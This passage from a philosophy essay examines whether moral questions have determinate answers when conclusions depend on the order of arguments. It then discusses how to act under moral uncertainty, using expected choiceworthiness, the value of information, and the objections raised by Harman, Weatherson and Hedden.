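Ingrid hears both arguments in either order, and hearing them again changes nothing. Someone who knew everything about her could read both results from the table and have nothing left to compute. In trial division, by contrast, the order doesn't affect the answer. Someone who divides 8,051 by the primes in descending order will find 97 before 83, but will still learn that 8,051 is composite.

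Suppose the arguments are in two books, and Ingrid will toss a coin to decide which to read first. Her credence that she will read the loss argument first is 0.5, so her credence that she will come to believe that eating octopus is wrong is also 0.5. But this is not a credence of 0.5 that it *is* wrong. When the coin lands, she will know what she is going to believe, but she will have learned nothing about whether eating octopus is wrong. If her sister has the same starting point and gets the opposite result, that result is just as good a reason to think that eating octopus is permissible.

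Ingrid could also choose a book without tossing the coin. If the moral answer depended on which book she read first, she could make eating octopus permissible by picking up the planning book first. The calculator that computes its own output contains the same mistake.

### Several ways to correct Bob

Ingrid is in the same position as Chappell's Bob, whose critics could correct him in several incompatible ways. Chappell suspected that such cases are very common, since there may always be some order of receiving information that would lead a person to radically different moral judgements. If so, he said, there are probably no facts about what anyone's morality is.

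Chappell's other worry is that nobody could be stubbornly wrong on Yudkowsky's account. Yudkowsky could reply that Ingrid should be judged by her starting point, whatever her present state. If she started with a commitment to hear both sides before deciding, she made a mistake by closing her mind after one book, even if nobody can now persuade her of it. But in the toy model Ingrid had no such commitment, so neither she nor her sister has made a mistake. On this account, a person can be stubbornly wrong only if their starting point already favours one route over another.

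Yudkowsky's defenders could respond to path dependence by choosing a privileged route, by counting only the verdicts that all routes share, or by accepting that some moral questions have no answer.

### Choosing a privileged route

Ingrid could read both books before forming an opinion, which seems fairer than either order. But she would then have to weigh the two arguments against each other, and the model has no rule for doing that, so removing the influence of the order doesn't give her an answer.

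Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that we can justify a privileged route. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. Some people who hold this view seem to assume that each person is already running a computation that works out their values, and is only logically uncertain about its output. Carlsmith objects that although there is something a person would do in any given situation, it takes a lot of interpretation to treat some of that behaviour as carrying out a single plan and the rest as noise or mistakes. What the person would do might depend on the weather, their breakfast, or which books they had read and in what order.

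If a paperclip maximizer's goal is written in one place in its program, its engineers can give it more knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. People's values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits, so idealization has to construct a counterpart to the machine's goal. Nobody can test idealization by checking whether it preserved the person's values, because on this view those values are whatever idealization produces.

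We could try to specify the procedure without mentioning the person's attitudes, for example by giving them full information. Carlsmith finds this the most attractive option, because a person with full information has nothing more to learn from the world. But a being able to hold that much information would be nothing like him. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns that compute something he can't understand. This being tells him it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith doesn't know whether the being has seen something precious or has turned into an alien. He adds that if David Hume was right that facts can't tell us what to want for its own sake, having all the facts won't resolve our conflicts between values.

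Alternatively, we could use whichever procedure the person actually favours. But people can be torn between procedures, just as they can between values. This option also implies that they can't be wrong about which procedure to use. Suppose Ingrid favours reading as widely as possible, and then learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist even though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She might reasonably doubt her procedure for this reason.

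Finally, we could use the procedure the person would favour after idealization, but this is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting system is the one that would win a vote under the best voting system. It also isn't enough that people endorse a procedure after going through it, because someone who brainwashed Ingrid into caring only about paperclips could make her grateful for the change.

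Yudkowsky can accept that choosing a route requires moral judgement, since he says the same about deciding which influences on our values are legitimate. But on his account, the judgement has to come from Ingrid's starting point. That might be enough to rule out brainwashing, but her starting point doesn't favour either of the two books, so it won't help her choose between them.

### What all the routes share

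Philosophers often deal with vague words by a method called supervaluation. They consider all the acceptable ways to make a vague word precise, which they call sharpenings. On the usual version, a claim is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate otherwise. We can treat each route through the arguments as a sharpening of "wrong". With a few more acts added to the toy model, the results might look like this:

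| Act | Loss argument first | Planning argument first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing an octopus for fun | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Killing an octopus painlessly and eating it | Wrong | Permissible | Indeterminate |
| Eating an octopus that died naturally | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

This gives Ingrid some answers that don't depend on what she reads first. Carlsmith thinks something similar may be true of his own possible idealized selves. They might disagree about a lot, but none of the remotely plausible ones would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats.

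Logical uncertainty is also possible under supervaluation. If we had specified the routes exactly, "Every route ends in 'impermissible' for eating octopus" would be a definite claim about the outputs of many computations. Ingrid could be unsure whether it was true, as mathematicians are about Goldbach's conjecture, and a single route that ended in "permissible" would refute it.

However, the results depend on which routes we count. If we include joining a cult or taking Yudkowsky's pill, hardly any moral claim will be true on every route. If we include only the routes that Ingrid's friends consider sensible, many more will be, but that result will depend largely on her friends' opinions. Some routes will also be borderline cases.

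Oddly, the method also lets an "or" statement be true when neither of its parts is. Each route in the toy model ends in either "wrong" or "permissible", so "Eating octopus is either wrong or permissible" is true on every route and counts as true. Neither "Eating octopus is wrong" nor "Eating octopus is permissible" counts as true, because neither is true on every route.

### Vague moral words

Moral questions can also be indeterminate because moral words are vague. Wen points out that many people think it is permissible to kill one person to save a billion but not to save five, and that some numbers in between seem borderline. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, describes a zygote that slowly develops into a child in an artificial incubator. At some point we would give it a higher moral status than a cat, and he asks whether it gains that status at a specific millisecond.

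If "wrong" names a fully specified computation that gives a verdict on every case, there has to be a sharp line between what is wrong and what isn't. Suppose the computation outputs "wrong" for killing one person to save five, and "permissible" for killing one to save a billion. As the number of people saved increases, at some point one more life, perhaps the 1,204th, must change the output. Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. Anyone who thinks "wrong" names a single computation of this kind has to be an epistemicist about it.

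Many people find it hard to believe that the 1,204th life could make the difference. The alternative, which Chappell suspected, is that many computations with slightly different thresholds fit Ingrid's brain and her use of "wrong" equally well. There would then be no fact about which of them she means, at least for borderline cases.

*Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (Hawthorne 2022) defends epistemicism about moral vagueness against several recent arguments. Williams discusses one difficulty for the view, which is about what fixes the boundaries. On Timothy Williamson's version of epistemicism, we can't know exactly where blue ends because the boundary depends on how the whole community uses the word "blue", and slightly different usage would have moved it. But if the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth really disagree with us about what is permissible, changes in usage don't move the boundary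 of "permissible", so Williamson's explanation doesn't work for that word.

In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) argues that if moral realism is true and morality is vague, the vagueness must be in the world and not only in our words. She thinks realists can't explain it as a feature of language, whether the reference of moral words shifts with usage or stays fixed. *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) replies that her argument against the explanation based on shifting reference assumes we could resolve moral indeterminacy by analysing linguistic data.

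On Yudkowsky's account, a moral question could lack an answer even without vagueness in the world, because what "wrong" refers to depends on the speaker's brain, which might not single out one computation.

### Leaving some questions open

The remaining response to path dependence is to accept that some moral questions have no answer. In the last post of his series, Gloor distinguishes uncertainty about our idealized values, which are what we would value if we were perfectly wise and informed, from having under-defined values. A person's values are under-defined if all the facts about their beliefs and psychology don't single out one set of values as theirs. Someone who is uncertain about their idealized values has something to discover, while someone with under-defined values may get different results each time they imagine going through reflection.

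Gloor thinks that most people's values are only partly there to be discovered. People can learn about options and implications they had missed. But they would also have to make many judgement calls about how to reflect, and he doubts that more time and information would make the right answers stand out. He compares doing good to being athletically fit. A marathon runner and a sprinter are fit in different ways, and someone who wants to get fit can find that they care about one kind, or be indifferent between them, without thinking that only one is real fitness.

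Under-defined values are often harmless, because filling in the details wouldn't change what a person does. Gloor thinks they are a problem if people leave them open by mistake, for example because they expect reflection to reveal a moral reality that doesn't exist. These people might have formed firmer convictions if they had known that nothing would settle the question for them.

Carlsmith thinks people have to create their values to some extent, and that they can reject their idealized selves even if every route of reflection leads to the same one. A friend of his was upset that his idealized self might turn out to be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject that self's authority. This makes sense if reflection leaves a question open. But if every route leads to the same answer, Yudkowsky could say that the friend's horror is itself a response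 to a moral consideration that the reflection must have left out.

In *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, Dougherty (2016) says that moral indeterminacy can cause anguish before a decision and leave people unsure afterwards how to feel about what someone did. He suggests that people can sometimes remove the indeterminacy through an agreement or a social convention, by taking on obligations and waiving claims against each other. For example, a group of friends could agree that nothing anyone says after midnight counts as a promise. This method wouldn't settle whether it is wrong to eat octopuses, because octopuses can't waive their claims.

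### What to believe when there is no answer

People who are uncertain about something can wonder about it, look for evidence and hope for a particular answer. Williams observes that these attitudes seem out of place when people know there is no fact to discover. How confident they should be in an indeterminate claim depends on what indeterminacy means. The table applies the theories he discusses to the toy model, assuming that Ingrid knows the results of both orders and gives them equal weight.

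| What indeterminacy is | Confidence that eating octopus is wrong | Confidence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| A definite answer that nobody can know | Between 0 and 1 | Whatever remains |
| Neither claim is true | 0 | 0 |
| Both claims are true | 1 | 1 |
| Each claim is true to some degree | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One claim is true, but it is indeterminate which | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

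If "permissible" just means "not wrong", the theories that recommend credence 0 in both claims or credence 1 in both break the rule that credences in a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Their defenders therefore need different rules for rational belief.

The 0.5 in the row about degrees of truth measures how true it is that eating octopus is wrong, not Ingrid's credence before she tossed her coin, which was also 0.5. If she used a biased coin that favoured the loss argument nine times in ten, her credence that she would come to think eating octopus is wrong would be 0.9, but the claim's degree of truth would still be 0.5. After the toss, she would know which opinion she was going to form, but the degree of truth wouldn't change.

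Williams develops the theory in the last row into an account he calls "mind making". Since it is indeterminate what Ingrid ought to believe, she has to make a judgement call and then stick to it in similar cases. Nobody can say that she chose wrongly without taking a side on the indeterminate question. But she knows that she could easily have reached the opposite judgement, and Williams thinks this is why such decisions feel uncomfortable.

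It can be hard to tell by introspection whether we are uncertain of a moral answer or there is no answer. One LessWrong commenter imagines two meals, one that would leave you happier and one that would leave you more satisfied. The commenter thinks there is no truth about which is better unless something fixes how much each benefit counts. Williams describes someone who can give a bag of goods to either an arts charity or a homeless charity. If this person were only uncertain and the two options were exactly tied in expected value, an extra penny for one charity would break the tie. But the philosopher Ruth Chang has pointed out that in hard cases like this, a small improvement to one option doesn't make the choice any easier. This is some evidence of indeterminacy, although people who are only uncertain may also have credences too imprecise for a penny to matter.

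Expressivists have trouble explaining how a moral question with no answer differs from one whose answer is unknown. If calling an act wrong only expresses disapproval, it is hard to see how borderline moral claims could differ from clear ones in whether they are true. Gamester's *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* sets out this problem and argues that expressivists can solve it.

### Does human reflection converge?

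How many moral questions have no answer depends partly on how people respond to arguments, which we can study. Ideally, we would rerun one person's reflection many times from the same starting point, changing only the order of the arguments, but people remember what they have heard. Researchers could instead randomly divide a large number of people into groups and give each group the same arguments in a different order until everyone had heard them all. If the differences between the groups shrank as people heard more, that would be evidence that order matters less in the long run. If the differences lasted, at least some people's conclusions would depend on the order.

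The experiments with philosophers and trolley cases are a small step in this direction, but they tested quick judgements about a few cases, so they don't show what would happen after years of reflection.

Disagreement between people is weaker evidence of path dependence. Ingrid and Bob might disagree after hearing every argument because they started with different values. Each could still have a single answer that they would reach by any route, and Yudkowsky's account requires only that for each of them to have a definite morality.

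Agreement can also be misleading. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. They would all end up with the same values, but he might still want to say that those values were wrong. So we would need to know why people's opinions converged as well as whether they did. No study could rule out later changes either, because people who disagree after ten years of discussion might agree after a hundred, and people who agree might later hear an argument that divides them.

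### Being unsure whether there is an answer

Ingrid can be unsure whether the octopus question has an answer, just as people can be unsure whether the continuum hypothesis has one. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that every acceptable route leads to the conclusion that eating octopus is wrong, 0.2 that every acceptable route leads to the conclusion that it is permissible, and 0.3 that the routes lead to different conclusions or never reach one. If she thinks a moral claim is true only when all the routes lead to it, her credence that eating octopus is wrong is 0.5 and her credence that it is permissible is 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is her credence that there is no answer.

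Now suppose Ingrid reads about an experiment in which the order of arguments had a lasting effect on people's opinions about animals. She thinks this result had a probability of 0.8 if there is no answer about octopuses, and 0.2 if there is one. The overall probability of the result was:

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.38

Her credence that there is no answer rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63. Her credence that eating octopus is wrong falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.26, and her credence that it is permissible falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.11. If she had been certain that there was an answer, either of the last two credences could have fallen only if the other rose. Instead, both fall by almost half, although she has learned nothing in favour of either side.

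The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that we shouldn't conclude that a moral question has no answer just because we can't decide between the arguments. Someone who can't decide is uncertain, and the claim that there is no answer needs its own defence. By this standard, Ingrid shouldn't raise her 0.3 just because she finds the loss argument and the planning argument equally convincing. But she would have a reason to raise it if she discovered that accepting either one would make her dismiss the other.

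Ingrid might also be unsure which routes are acceptable. If her starting point determines which ones are, then whether they agree about octopuses is another output she hasn't worked out. If it doesn't, there may be no fact about whether the octopus question has an answer, and she couldn't use more evidence about how people reflect to determine whether her 0.3 should be 0 or 1.

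## Choosing and deliberating while the moral answer is unknown

Ingrid may have to order dinner before she has answered the octopus question. If her uncertainty is logical, that fact affects how she should compare the moral risks of her options and how much she should think before choosing. Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect her choice at all, and we can use the comparison with mathematics to test their arguments.

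MacAskill and colleagues recommend, as a default, choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness, on a given moral theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. We multiply the choiceworthiness of an act on each theory by our credence in that theory, and add up the results:

EC(act) = P(T₁) × CW₁(act) + P(T₂) × CW₂(act) + …

They call the option with the highest total "appropriate", meaning roughly that a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would choose it. They don't claim that this option is morally right.

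Maximizing expected choice-worthiness means weighing the stakes as well as the probabilities. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden describes someone who is 51% confident that having an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous. A person who acted on their favourite theory, the one they think most likely, would have the abortion. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2019), MacAskill and Ord argue against the favourite-theory rule and for maximizing expected choice-worthiness.

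### One scale or two

Suppose a restaurant keeps a live octopus in a tank, and Ingrid could release it into the sea without the owner's permission. She is certain that "right" names computation A, but she hasn't worked out A's result, which also depends on the owner's losses. She has a credence of 0.7 that A gives the rescue +1, and 0.3 that A gives it −2. The rescue's expected choiceworthiness is (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 2) = +0.1. Leaving the octopus in the tank is worth 0, so she should release it.

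Now suppose Ingrid has worked out both computations but doesn't know which one the word "right" refers to. She has a credence of 0.7 that it refers to A, which gives the rescue +1, and 0.3 that it refers to B, which gives the rescue −2 because people couldn't justify a rule that allowed such thefts. The sum is the same, but the numbers now come from two different scales.

Many moral theories specify only how differences in choiceworthiness compare. We can multiply all of such a theory's numbers by 2, or add 5 to them all, without changing what the theory implies. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise assign different numbers, 10 and 50, to the same temperature. If we assign 0 to the option of leaving the octopus, we can still choose the size of the units.

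| | Value with credence 0.7 | Value with credence 0.3 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of A unknown | +1 | −2 | +0.1 |
| Output of A unknown, all numbers doubled | +2 | −4 | +0.2 |
| "Right" names A or B | +1 | −2 | +0.1 |
| "Right" names A or B, only B's numbers doubled | +1 | −4 | −0.5 |

If Ingrid is uncertain only about A's output, she should release the octopus whichever units she uses, because changing the units affects both numbers equally. But her choice depends on how B's units compare with A's if she is uncertain what "right" refers to, and neither computation determines how the units compare.

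Hedden gives the example of a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Suppose we are unsure whether to judge the result by total or average happiness. If we use those totals and averages as the choiceworthiness scores, we should adopt the policy unless we are more than 99.99999999% confident of the average view. We could multiply the average view's scores by a large number, but neither theory determines which number.

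Andrew Sepielli proposed early on that we match the scales using cases that the theories agree about. The total and average views agree about worlds with one inhabitant, so we could give a world containing one person with 10 units of happiness the same value on both. But if two people each have 10 units, the total is 20 and the average is still 10. The theories also agree about how much better some two-person worlds are than others, and matching the scales on those worlds instead would give a different exchange rate.

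Another proposal, by Jacob Ross, is to infer how much is at stake according to a moral theory from judgements about what uncertain people should do. If we think someone should order the vegetarian dish whenever their credence in a strict theory about animals exceeds 0.01, we can infer how much is at stake according to that theory. Hedden objects that this is circular if we wanted a theory of choice under moral uncertainty to tell us what uncertain people should do.

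The fixed-computation view suggests that Ingrid could find the exchange rate by thinking if her starting point includes a way of weighing A's concerns against B's. The exchange rate would then be an output of one larger computation. If her starting point doesn't include this, there may be no exchange rate to find.

A single computation doesn't always provide a usable scale either. Hedden's example is a theory that prohibits any risk of murdering someone, however small the risk and however great the benefit. An expected-value calculation can't represent this theory's ranking of actions with ordinary numbers. If A includes such a rule, Ingrid can't average over A's possible outputs, even if she is certain that "right" names A.

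### What an answer is worth

Ingrid could also think for longer before she acts. Suppose she is considering opening the tanks of an octopus farm. This would be worth +10 if A approves of it and −20 if A doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Her credence that A approves is 0.6, so opening the tanks scores:

(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2

She therefore leaves the farm alone. But if she could find out A's answer first, she would open the tanks if A approved and do nothing otherwise:

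(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Without the answer, the best she can do is 0, so the answer is worth 6. She should be willing to give up anything worth less than 6 to get the answer, such as a few evenings. Economists call this the value of information, and *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* introduces a series of posts that apply it to moral questions.

Thinking seldom gives certainty, however. Suppose an inquiry reaches the right verdict with probability r, whichever verdict is right. If Ingrid follows its advice, her expected score is:

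(0.6 × r × 10) − (0.4 × (1 − r) × 20) = 14r − 8

An inquiry that is right 80% of the time is worth 3.2, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth only 0.4. Below about 57% it is worth nothing, because Ingrid should leave the farm alone whatever she concludes. We have no independent way to measure how reliable moral thinking is, so she can't easily tell whether hers is worth 3.2 or nothing.

Inquiry also has no value if there is no answer to find. If her verdict depended only on which of two books she read first, she might believe that reading them gained her something worth 6, but she would have done just as well by tossing a coin. If she has a credence of 0.5 that there is no answer, and would regard both options as equally good in that case, the value of a perfect inquiry falls from 6 to 3.

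A real moral inquiry is hard to quantify for other reasons too. The +10 and −20 are outputs of A, so Ingrid has to estimate the stakes before she has finished thinking about them. She might also discover a new option while thinking, such as buying the farm. If she found a good argument, other people could use it, so its total value could be much greater than its value to her.

### An engineer's unverified calculation

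All this assumes that Ingrid should take her moral uncertainty into account. It seems obvious that people should take mathematical uncertainty into account. Suppose an engineer designing a footbridge knows the weight of the deck, the strength of the cables and the size of the largest crowd. A long calculation implies that thin cables will hold, but nobody has checked it, and she has a credence of 0.99 that it is correct. Thick cables would certainly hold but would cost £50,000 more. The city counts a collapse as a loss of £20 million.

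Thin cables carry an expected loss of £200,000 (1% of £20 million), so she should use thick ones unless she can get the calculation checked. A perfect check would have a 99% chance of saving £50,000, so it is worth up to £49,500. Using thin cables without a check would be reckless even if the calculation turned out to be correct.

The engineer has all the relevant measurements, so her uncertainty is logical. If Ingrid's is logical too, an argument against hedging in ethics should either apply to the engineer as well or depend on some difference between the two cases.

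### Blame

In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) argues that a person's moral beliefs and credences are usually irrelevant to how they should act. She imagines a father who taught his son to drive and has promised to teach his daughter. After hearing some conservative speeches, he has a credence of 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is seriously wrong. If he thinks the possible wrong is serious enough, the expected-choiceworthiness rule implies that he should break his promise. Harman thinks he should keep it, and that his daughter could reasonably resent him if he didn't.

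Harman's main argument is about blame. If people should act on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should do what it requires, and isn't to blame for doing it. But Harman thinks a Mafia member who kills innocent people is clearly to blame, even if he sincerely believes that loyalty requires it. By contrast, a woman who gives her husband poison that she has every reason to believe is his medicine isn't to blame, because she doesn't know that she is poisoning him.

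The engineer can still hedge under this argument. If she had the calculation checked carefully, and the bridge fell because everyone had missed an error, most people would excuse her. Harman also thinks people should act on their non-moral credences, which include the engineer's credence about the cables.

But if the fixed-computation view is true, the Mafia member is also mistaken about what a computation outputs. Harman can still explain why we blame him and not the engineer. She holds that people are blameworthy when they care too little about what in fact matters morally. The engineer cares about the people on her bridge, but the Mafia member doesn't care enough about his victims.

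This explanation is less convincing when the moral mistake resembles an error in a long calculation. Ingrid might care a great deal about octopuses and still miss a subtle argument that it is wrong to eat them. Harman holds that believing that a wrong act is required involves caring too little about the features that make it wrong. A defender of the fixed-computation view can reply that Ingrid might care about all the right features but not have worked out how they combine.

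### Motives

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares two people who might take a risk. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but might contain arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded that it is permissible. In the story she is right, but she isn't certain. Weatherson thinks it would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the bottle but permissible for Martha to order a steak.

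He argues that the obvious principle for criticizing Martha is self-defeating. Suppose it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when another option is definitely permissible. If Martha is certain of this principle, is unsure whether eating steak is wrong and knows that vegetables are permissible, she can deduce that eating steak is wrong, so she can't consistently remain unsure. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem because its defenders call the risky act inappropriate rather than wrong.

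Weatherson's main objection to hedging concerns Martha's motive. She has decided that the cow's interests don't outweigh her dinner, so if she refuses the steak, it must be because she wants to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be. He follows Michael Smith in calling this motive a kind of fetishism. Good people care about their friends, fairness and other people's suffering, and don't need a further desire to do whatever is right. Similarly, he thinks it would be perverse to give up an enjoyable evening with friends for an art gallery only because a theory of welfare that one thinks is probably false ranks art more highly.

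The engineer doesn't have this motive. She uses thick cables because she doesn't want anyone to die, and she doesn't need to care about arithmetic for its own sake. Weatherson himself says that people who aren't certain a bridge is safe don't cross it.

Ingrid's motive could be similar to the engineer's. She might refuse the octopus because she cares about the animal and isn't sure how much its lost months should count. This fits Yudkowsky's view that people making moral decisions aren't trying to predict their own output. But Ingrid would have the motive that Weatherson criticizes if she cared nothing for octopuses and abstained only because A might condemn eating them. Sepielli (2016) argues that hedging doesn't require this motive and that the motive isn't bad. He also argues that whether people should hedge doesn't depend on the quality of their motives in the way the objection requires.

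Weatherson (2019) developed his position in *Normative Externalism*, which argues that people should live up to the correct principles even if they accept different ones. He applies a similar view to belief, and there it does seem to threaten the engineer. Russell's (2020) review of the book discusses the example of Milica, whose reliable friend tells her he saw someone they know at the mall. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at processing testimony. Russell thinks she clearly should become less confident, but Weatherson argues that she shouldn't, because the drug is no evidence about who was at the mall and her friend is as reliable as ever.

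Suppose the engineer did her calculation correctly, then learned she had taken a drug that makes most people bad at arithmetic. The drug is no evidence about the cables either, so the same reasoning seems to imply that she should stay confident and use the thin ones. Few people would trust a bridge built that way. Harman is more cautious about a case of this kind, and finds it plausible that someone who has reasoned well should lose some confidence when a person they respect tells them the reasoning is bad.

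### Access to the answer

Hedden asks why we need to know what people should do given their moral uncertainty. We have good reason to consider their uncertainty about ordinary facts, because someone may have no way of knowing, for example, that a bottle of painkillers contains rat poison, and telling them to do whatever would in fact be best is little help. But Hedden suggests that fundamental moral truths may be a priori. If so, nothing in principle prevents anyone from knowing them, and everyone's evidence already entails them.

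This argument would apply equally to the engineer. She too could in principle work out the correct result a priori from what she already knows. If that made her uncertainty irrelevant, we would have to tell her to use thin cables if the calculation is correct and thick ones if it isn't. She can't follow this advice until somebody checks the calculation. So even if people could in principle work something out, it doesn't follow that they shouldn't hedge in the meantime.

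Hedden has other arguments that do distinguish the two cases. He agrees with Weatherson that moral hedging requires a fetishistic motive, and he doubts that moral ignorance excuses people as ordinary ignorance does. He also accepts that Ingrid has good reasons to keep thinking, because the true moral theory will usually imply that she should improve her moral beliefs. But it is hard to say how long she should think unless we use her credences. Learning whether A approves of opening the tanks would gain her 10 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. The figure of 6 is the average of these gains, weighted by her credences.

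### Acting in line with one's beliefs

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that people are sometimes rationally required to hedge. He relies on an "enkratic" conception of rationality, on which the rational choice depends on people's beliefs about how valuable or choiceworthy their options are. If Ingrid believes that eating octopus is terribly wrong and eats it for a trivial pleasure, she seems irrational even if her belief is false. It would be strange if her moral beliefs mattered when she was certain but became irrelevant when her credence fell to 0.9.

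Hedden gives a different explanation of what is wrong with acting against one's moral beliefs. He thinks Ingrid should make her beliefs and actions match, but that if her moral belief is false, she should do this by giving up the belief. This isn't enough. If the engineer has wrongly concluded that thin cables will break, it would be best for her to find the mistake, but until she does, she would be irrational to install them.

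Harman gives a counterexample to the idea that people should always follow the principles they accept. Mary believes that a bad way of reasoning is a good one, and uses it to reach a conclusion that her evidence doesn't support. Her confidence in the method doesn't justify the conclusion. But the example shows only that beliefs about how to reason don't determine by themselves whether a conclusion is justified. Tarsney can accept that and still hold that moral beliefs are relevant to what it is rational to do.

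A defender of hedging could also answer the argument about blame by separating rationality from blamelessness. The Mafia member might act rationally, given his beliefs, and still be to blame for murder. Harman would object that claims about what someone should do relative to a bad moral outlook are true but uninteresting. Sepielli, in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017), replies that the theory should use the credences people ought to have, given their evidence. Harman had considered a similar change and thought a killer whose certainty was justified would still be blameworthy. Sepielli's proposal also can't require Ingrid to have an ideal thinker's credences, because then she would have nothing to hedge against.

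### Rules for choosing rules

Ingrid can also be uncertain about how to act when she is uncertain. For the octopus farm, maximizing expected choiceworthiness favours leaving it alone, because opening the tanks scores −2. But she thinks A probably approves, so she would open them if she acted on the answer she found more likely. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in the expected-choiceworthiness rule and 0.4 in the rule of acting on the more likely answer. To account for this uncertainty, she needs a rule for combining the two, but she might be uncertain about that rule as well, which could lead to an infinite regress.

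Externalists use the regress to argue for their view. If some rule must eventually apply to Ingrid whether or not she believes in it, they ask why the moral rules themselves shouldn't apply in the same way. Tarsney devotes a chapter to the problem. The disagreement might shrink at each level. If one rule favoured giving £100 to charity and another favoured giving nothing, the rules for combining them might favour £40 or £60, and the next rules £48 or £52. Ingrid could stop once the difference was trivial. But nothing guarantees that the amounts will get closer together, and there is no halfway point between opening the tanks and leaving them closed.

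The fixed-computation view may stop the regress in one sense. If A evaluates ways of making decisions as well as acts, then "What should I do, given that I haven't finished working out A?" is another input to A, and so is every further question about which rule to use. If A also returns answers to these questions, one computation settles them all, and Ingrid doesn't need an endless series of separate standards.

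But she still has to find those answers. Working out which rule A favours might take her longer than working out whether A approves of opening the tanks, and she might have to decide tonight. She has the same difficulty as Savage's gambler, who has to calculate whether a calculation is worth doing. The view also helps less if she doesn't know whether "right" refers to A or B, because A and B could favour different ways of deciding between A and B.

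The engineer could start a similar regress by asking whether minimizing expected loss is the right way to choose cables. In practice, she avoids this by following a safety code that requires a large margin for error. Ingrid could follow a rule of thumb, such as not killing animals for small pleasures when she is in serious doubt, without first proving that it is the best rule. Engineers can revise their codes when bridges collapse, but if Ingrid's rule is a bad one, she may never see evidence of it.
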